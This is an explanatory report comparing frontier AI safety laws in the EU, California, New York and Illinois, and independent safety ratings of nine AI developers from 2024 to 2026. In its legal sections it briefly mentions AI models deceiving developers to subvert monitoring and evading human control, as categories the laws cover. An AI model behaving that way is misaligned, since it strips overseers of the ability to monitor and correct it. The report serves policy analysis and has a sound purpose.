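# Have AI safety laws raised the lowest-rated AI developers? Evidence from independent ratings, 2024–2026

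## What do the laws require, of which developers, and since when?

AI safety laws for frontier models place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with the help of an AI model or the loss of human control over a model. The first duties began to apply in the European Union on 2 August 2025, under the AI Act, and in California on 1 January 2026, under SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that closely follow California's and start in 2027.

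Outside groups were already rating AI developers on safety by then. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded nine of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places. The other six were Meta, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI, and Mistral of France. The industry's average grade is the wrong measure for catastrophic risk, because the laws could improve it without changing much at those six companies.

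If eight of the nine developers had no risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the ninth had a 5% risk, the average would be about 0.6%. The world would still face a 5% risk, and extra care at the eight safe companies would not lower it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, like a dike that protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch. But carelessness matters in proportion to what a company's models can do, because a careless company with a weak model cannot do much damage.

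In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators favoured “avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier” (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archive copy of the enacted text). They acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. They justified compulsion on the grounds that, although the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, “not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient”.

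### Frameworks, evaluations and transparency reports

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets the level at which that ability becomes unacceptable without safeguards. It also lists the safeguards the developer will apply to models that reach that level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to publish a safety framework, before any law required one.

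A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached the level. Testers might question the model on laboratory work with viruses, or have it try to break into a simulated company network. They often disable its refusals of harmful requests to find out what a malicious user could do with it.

If a developer publishes the results, it usually does so in a model card or system card released with the model. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" at the same time, and a model card counts as one if it contains the required information.

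### The European Union

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous.

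These duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whatever its home country. They still apply if the provider releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, as most of the six lowest-rated developers do.

Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. So EU law requires testing for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or set a pass mark.

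Most large providers use the Code of Practice for details of how to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is meant only for providers of systemic-risk models. Its signatories commit to writing a safety framework and sending the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it is released. They also commit to evaluating these models for risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and loss of control. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means.

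Signatories to the Code send their frameworks to the AI Office and need not publish them in full. The chapter provides for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore meet its European duties with a framework that no outside rater has seen. This makes a missing public framework weak evidence of a breach in Europe, though it would be strong evidence in California.

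The European duties arrived in stages:

- On 2 August 2025 they began to apply to newly released models.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, lists the tools: the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.
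- On 2 August 2027 the duties reach models that were already on the market before August 2025.

For the first year, then, the duties were binding but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable, but it postponed other parts of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for many high-risk AI systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to read the delay as a general slowdown, because the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement still took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, under the new rules the office alone supervises an AI system whose developer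 also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a developer runs on its own model.

### California

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

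A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
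- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the whole process internally
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

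The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

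Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only contain basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

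Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test built to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public cannot read the reports but will get an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027.

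The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. (Some summaries give $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft.) The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company above the compute threshold that earns less than $500 million has duties under the statute but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

SB 53 puts less pressure on a careless company than its length suggests. In an analysis of the bill for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach “very light-touch” and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework, it has some reason to keep that framework vague.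 Commitments to specific tests and thresholds are much easier for the Attorney General to enforce than vague or minimal ones. The ban on materially false or misleading statements limits outright deception, but it doesn't make a modest framework more ambitious.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the committee's list of late changes, legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill. The last two changes excluded smaller companies and companies behind the frontier, and several of the lowest-rated developers are in one of these groups.

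California still has no binding safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) pointed out in November 2026 in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed one the next day. His plan includes baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency shutdown powers for the state, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. The plan is a proposal, so it cannot explain anything developers did before he announced it.

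### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a requirement for annual independent audits, and coverage of models made by knowledge distillation. The loss of the distillation clause matters most for the weakest developers. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a company behind the frontier catch up cheaply and can take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

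The remaining New York law resembles SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same framework, but it is stricter in a few places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed.

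The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration opened on 10 November 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its thresholds match those of California and New York, and its penalties match New York's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection take effect on 1 January 2027, and those for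 the framework and the audit take effect on 1 January 2028.

The audit is annual. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the auditor must get access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the Senate-engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, failure to commission the audit is itself a violation. The auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The audit should therefore expose broken commitments, but it is poorly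 suited to dealing with a framework that contains very few.

### Which of the nine developers fall under each law

No state has published a list of the developers its law covers. Bot Mutiny noted that neither New York's statute nor the state's announcement names any. Outsiders therefore have to infer coverage from revenue and training compute, and most developers don't disclose their training compute.

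Where a developer does publish the size of a model and of its training data, a standard rule of thumb gives a fair estimate. One multiplies six by the number of parameters active at each step, and then by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

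That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The same calculation gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the largest open model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series and 4.4 × 10²⁴ for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, both from 2025. Newer models from these companies may well have passed 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than twenty times the compute of any of the three models, so SB 53 probably does not cover the three companies, though undisclosed training runs leave some doubt. Revenue rules out Z.ai, which earned far less than $500 million in 2025, and Mistral, which also fell short. Alibaba's revenue is far above that level, so its coverage depends on compute. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, but Cooley points out that California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere.

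Meta reported that training its 2024 model Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold, and it has ample resources to have passed 10²⁶ since. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. The revenue of xAI's affiliates, including the social network X, counts towards the $500 million threshold.

The European Commission keeps a list of the Code's signatories. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the refusal the day before the duties began, and added that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Alibaba, DeepSeek and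 Z.ai are not on the list. Providers without systemic-risk models may also sign the safety chapter, so Mistral's signature does not prove that the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to it, though they probably do.

Of the six lowest-rated developers, probably only Meta and xAI have to publish a framework under SB 53. The state-law columns in the table cover the duties of large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois entries are for 2027, when a developer's 2026 revenue will determine whether it counts as large.

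| Developer | Code of Practice | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full (as Google) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
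| Meta | Refused | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| xAI | Signed Safety and Security chapter only | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Probably covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not on the list | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
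| Z.ai | Not on the list | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

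## Who rates AI developers on safety, and what do the ratings measure?

Outsiders learn about a developer's safety work mostly from documents the developer chose to publish. A few nonprofits and one university group turn these documents into grades, percentages or lists. Their results can differ because they assess different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers a company's whole approach to safety, scored Google DeepMind well above Meta, 2.01 points to 1.32. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, scored only the companies' safety frameworks and put Meta slightly ahead, 21% to 20%. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on threat scenarios and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion.

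### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its index twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. No other rating covers all six of the lowest-rated developers. FLI picks companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

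The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): which dangerous-capability evaluations a company ran on its current flagship models, how hard its testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders tested the models before release.
- **Current harms** (9): results on public safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against tampering, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
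- **Safety frameworks** (4): how the published framework identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who in the company is responsible for them.
- **Existential safety** (4): the company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used in-house, its safety research, and its support for other people's.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
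- **Information sharing** (10): disclosure of how models should behave, participation in voluntary schemes, incident reporting, and the company's stance on regulation.

FLI's staff first gather evidence on each indicator. For the Summer 2026 edition, they used model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that rarely appear in public documents, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before. The graders therefore had only the public record for four of the six lowest-rated developers. Those four also did badly on an indicator of whether a company answered the survey.

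A panel of seven experts, most of them academics, reviews the evidence. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. FLI supplies grading scales but no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a missing test for biological weapons as decisive, while another gives it no more weight than a missing bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws). FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a D reflects agreement or a split panel.

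Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so the overall grade can miss the effect of a law. Mistral came last in Summer 2026 with 0.33 points and got an F for its framework because it had not published one. If it published a framework as good as Meta's, which earned a C- (1.7 points), its framework score would rise from zero to 1.7, and its overall score would rise by 1.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.28, to 0.61. That is still an F, because a D- starts at 0.7. A company could therefore do the main thing SB 53 requires of large developers and get the same failing grade. The grade for the framework domain is more likely to show the law's effect.

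The grades also depend partly on the laws. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company can earn credit for signing before it changes anything else. The effect is small. If a reviewer weighted those ten indicators equally, the signature would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. Reviewers also received summaries of the Code, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as context, though FLI told them to use their own judgement. They received a similar guide to Chinese regulation. In its recommendations to Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, FLI wrote that their ratings largely reflect that regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

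FLI acknowledges that it cannot check companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that does more but doesn't publish it. The risk assessment domain is meant to credit tests a company has carried out, not promises, but the panel can only credit tests it knows about. The current-harms domain comes closest to measuring behaviour, since outside groups run the benchmarks on the models themselves. These benchmarks test things like refusal of harmful requests and honesty under pressure, which are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a dangerous model. The domain now also covers military use, so a military contract can lower a company's grade even if its handling of catastrophic risks hasn't changed.

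### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only the frameworks. In December 2025 it published scores for the twelve companies that had issued one. It left out model cards and research papers because a framework commits a company to ongoing practices, while a model card may describe something the company did once. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all public documents, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. SaferAI has kept updating its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to FLI.

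The scorers apply 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification**: does the company cover the known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how a model could lead to a catastrophe?
- **Risk analysis and evaluation**: how much risk will the company accept, and which measurable thresholds show that a model has exceeded it?
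- **Risk treatment**: what safeguards will the company apply at each threshold, and how will it check that they work?
- **Risk governance**: who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it?

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework contains nothing on that subject. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

A criterion on sharing evaluation results shows how a sentence becomes a score. xAI's framework listed several kinds of information that the company "may publish", including benchmark results. The list was fairly thorough, but "may" left xAI free to publish nothing, and the scorers gave it 25%. This criterion makes up 85% of an item on transparency. The other 15% is for a promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings, which xAI had not made. The item's score was therefore:

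0.85 × 25% + 0.15 × 0% ≈ 21%

The transparency item is a tenth of the section on monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. The weight of the original criterion in the total is:

0.85 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 ≈ 1.06%

xAI's sentence thus contributed about 0.27 percentage points to its overall score of 16%. Anthropic scored 90% on the same criterion. If xAI had matched it, its total would have risen by only 0.7 points. This makes the total hard to inflate with a token edit, but it also means that one important change of wording barely shows in it. To find such a change one has to go down to the individual criteria, and SaferAI makes that possible by publishing its reasons for every score, with quotations.

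The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Of the lowest-rated developers, the ranking includes only Meta and xAI. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework to score, so the ranking omits them rather than placing them last. Scoring all four as zero would lower the median only to 16%, but it would lower the minimum, which matters more for catastrophic risk, from 8% to 0%.

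SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring company on each criterion. With the usual weights, the result was 54%, three times the median of 18%. Every provision behind that figure already appeared in some company's published framework, so the immaturity of the field alone cannot explain the low median. Carrying out the provisions would take more work than copying them, however. Copying the best practices would yield 75% in risk governance, where the median was 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis, partly because no company had stated in numbers how likely and how severe a catastrophe it was prepared to accept.

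The main weakness of these scores is that they measure companies' written commitments without checking whether companies follow them. A developer with a detailed document that nobody follows scores better than one with careful staff and a thin document. SaferAI also checks whether a framework sets thresholds but not whether they are appropriate, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The percentages also depend on human judgement, although two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

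FLI's ratings of company frameworks are not independent of SaferAI's, because FLI takes its indicators for the framework domain from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence. FLI's panel does decide the grades. But if both organizations find that a company's framework has improved, that is not much stronger evidence than if only one does.

### Trackers of published policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a simpler measure, which is whether a company has published a safety framework at all. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have, with the dates they published and last updated their frameworks. In December 2025, it also named companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't delivered one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise and don't appear.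 METR says it does not endorse the content of a framework by listing it.

A list like this doesn't show whether a framework is good or poor, but it has an advantage over every grade for studying causes, because readers can compare its dates with the dates the laws took effect. It also leaves very little room for a biased or careless rater to make mistakes.

In a separate report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR examines the content of each framework by checking for nine elements: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updates. According to METR's table, Meta's framework has all nine, while xAI's has six and lacks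 the conditions for halting development, the commitment on testing, and the timetable.

METR gives these ticks for as little as one relevant passage, while a high score from SaferAI requires detail. For example, METR credits xAI with a provision on the security of model weights, but SaferAI, which looked for precisely defined measures against theft of the weights and proof that they would be enough, gave xAI 0%. A developer that wanted to satisfy a new law with as little effort as possible could add a paragraph on each of the three missing elements, and only a rating like SaferAI's would show how little it had added.

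The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades how well companies kept their Seoul promises. It covers the sixteen companies that made the promise at the summit itself, among them Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. Their deadline was 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. No company got higher than a B-, and six got an F. The grades reflect the commitments as written and, where there is public evidence, whether the company carried them out. When the tracker went online, its creator described the grades as one opinionated take and advised readers not to take them too seriously. They are most useful as a record of how much these companies had done under a public promise with a deadline, before any of the laws applied.

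AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covered much more than companies' frameworks, including their safety research. It scored companies harshly, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to FLI, which uses its record of safety research. That was six weeks after the European duties began and more than three months before those under California's SB 53. AI Lab Watch can therefore help establish where companies started, but not how they responded to SB 53.

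### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures disclosure in general. It scores companies out of 100 on how openly they describe their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The disclosures it covers include the models' size and components. The first two editions came out in October 2023 and May 2024, and the third in December 2025.

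*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes how researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Z.ai. The researchers chose indicators, gathered information on each company, scored it, and then let the company clarify its practices and disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) states that Meta wrote the report on its own model, while the Stanford team had to write the reports for xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. As with FLI's survey, most of the lowest-rated developers left outsiders to gather information about their practices.

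A high transparency score does not prove that a developer is safe. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers that release their models' weights scored higher on average in every domain than the eight that don't, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still ranked in the bottom half. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, so the more transparent company may be taking the greater risk.

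The third edition, published in 2025, is also in effect a pre-law measurement for the five companies, even though it appeared four months after the European duties began. It assessed Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3, Mistral Medium 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. All five models came out before August 2025, and the AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring such older models into line. The edition is hard to compare with earlier ones too, because the team changed the indicators for the first time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

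### Raters with a stake in the result

Several of these groups openly support stricter rules for AI companies. When FLI released its Summer 2026 index, its chair, Max Tegmark, warned that “AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff”, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In October 2025, FLI also organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and how it engages with safety regulation, so a company that tested its models very well but lobbied against every AI bill would lose marks. However, with equal weights within the domain, these two indicators together make up only about 3% of the overall score.

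FLI's donors have interests of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. His donation evidently did not make the panel lenient toward his company xAI, which it gave a failing grade in Summer 2026.

FLI says it chose its panel members for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that officially sponsored SB 53. She therefore helps produce grades that others might use to judge a law her organization campaigned for, though this is no reason to doubt her honesty.

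OpenAI has gone much further in questioning its critics' motives. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that had opposed its move to a for-profit structure. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the question of who funds them. Encode's Nathan Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that people might simply care about the issue. Landymore reported in Futurism that Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, also received a subpoena and told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to. OpenAI is not neutral, since both FLI and The Midas Project grade it. But The Midas Project also campaigns. Its first major campaign pressed Cognition, a startup that builds coding agents, to publish a safety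 policy.

METR and SaferAI have a different kind of stake because they helped create what they assess. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and offers to help companies that are considering one. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, and then scored that framework 24%, the third-highest result of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed its contribution and published its reasoning, so anyone can check whether the score was generous.

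A rater's bias matters less for judging whether the laws worked if it stays constant. If FLI's panel marked every company half a grade too low in every edition, the changes between editions would still be right. A shifting bias would distort those changes, for example if reviewers became harsher towards a company after a public fight over regulation. FLI's grades are the most exposed to this because reviewers choose their own weights and their individual marks aren't public. SaferAI's criterion scores are less exposed, and METR's publication dates are hardly exposed at all. Where a grade conflicts with a document, the document deserves more trust.

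### Which changes each instrument could detect

The table covers four kinds of change that a law might cause. The instruments detect new documents well but safer conduct poorly, because none of them lets its raters observe what happens inside a company. A developer that began testing its models properly but told nobody would get the same rating on every instrument as one that did nothing.

| Instrument | Lowest-rated developers covered | New document | Better document | Evaluation the developer ran | Safer conduct |
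|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's AI Safety Index | All six | Yes | Yes, in the framework grade | Only if published or reported in the survey | Partly, through benchmarks and known incidents |
| SaferAI's framework scores | Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes, criterion by criterion | No | No |
| METR's list of policies | Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai | Yes, with its date | No | No | No |
| METR's common elements | Meta, xAI | Yes | Only if it adds a missing element | No | No |
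| The Midas Project's Seoul tracker | Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai | Yes | Yes, roughly | Only with public evidence | Only with public evidence of a kept or broken promise |
| AI Lab Watch | Some, including Meta | Not after September 2025 | Not after September 2025 | Not after September 2025 | Not after September 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | All except Z.ai | Yes, if it discloses more about the model | Yes, if it discloses more about the model | Only if disclosed | No |

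## Did the lowest scores rise after the laws took effect?

Most of the lowest scores fell. Between the last two editions of FLI's index, Meta's overall score rose, while those of xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell. Mistral joined the index and ranked last. But a lower score doesn't prove that a company became less careful, and some of these declines probably had more to do with the grading than with the companies.

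The table gives every overall score since the index began, on FLI's scale of 0 to 4.3. The first row lists the legal duties in force when FLI stopped collecting evidence.

| | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in force | None | None | EU, for new models | EU, for new models; SB 53 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
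| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence for its Winter 2025 edition until 8 November 2025, three months after the European duties began and about eight weeks before SB 53 took effect. It stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect but two months before the European Commission could fine anyone. Therefore, no edition so far can show the effects of European enforcement.

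### The floor and the gap

Five of the lowest-rated developers appear in both of the last two editions. Their average score fell by almost a quarter:

Winter 2025: (1.17 + 1.12 + 1.10 + 1.02 + 0.98) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.08

Summer 2026: (1.32 + 0.88 + 0.87 + 0.65 + 0.47) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.84

The top three companies' average barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32. Calculated from unrounded averages, the gap between the two groups widened from about 1.28 points to 1.48. Counting Mistral among the lowest-rated developers brings their Summer 2026 average down to 0.75 and widens the gap to 1.56.

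The average of 0.84 would have been lower without Meta's gain. The other four companies' average fell from 1.07 in Winter 2025 to 0.72 in Summer 2026. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, xAI 0.52, Z.ai 0.24 and Alibaba Cloud 0.11.

The lowest score, which matters more than any average for catastrophic risk, also fell, from 0.98 in Winter 2025 (Alibaba Cloud) to 0.33 in Summer 2026 (Mistral). Without Mistral, the Summer 2026 minimum would be DeepSeek's 0.47, and the drop would be 0.51 points instead of 0.65. The extra 0.14 points are not evidence of a decline, because FLI did not grade Mistral the year before, and it may have been just as weak then.

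In every edition of the index since the first, the company in last place was one that FLI had just added: DeepSeek in Summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026. The lowest score therefore depends heavily on which companies FLI includes.

The lowest score could also rise just because companies leave the index. FLI kept DeepSeek in the Summer 2026 edition only as an exception, so the company may be missing from the next one. If DeepSeek and Mistral both left and no other score changed, the minimum would almost double, from 0.33 to 0.65, even though no company had become safer. Only comparisons that follow the same companies from one edition to the next are good evidence here.

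### A baseline from before the laws

The Winter 2025 scores are an imperfect baseline. By then, the European duties were already binding, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, and both Meta and xAI had published new versions of their frameworks that summer. If the laws made companies act early, these scores would already include some of the effect.

The Summer 2025 edition, published in July 2025, avoids this problem better. Four of the lowest-rated developers have appeared in every edition since then.

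| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
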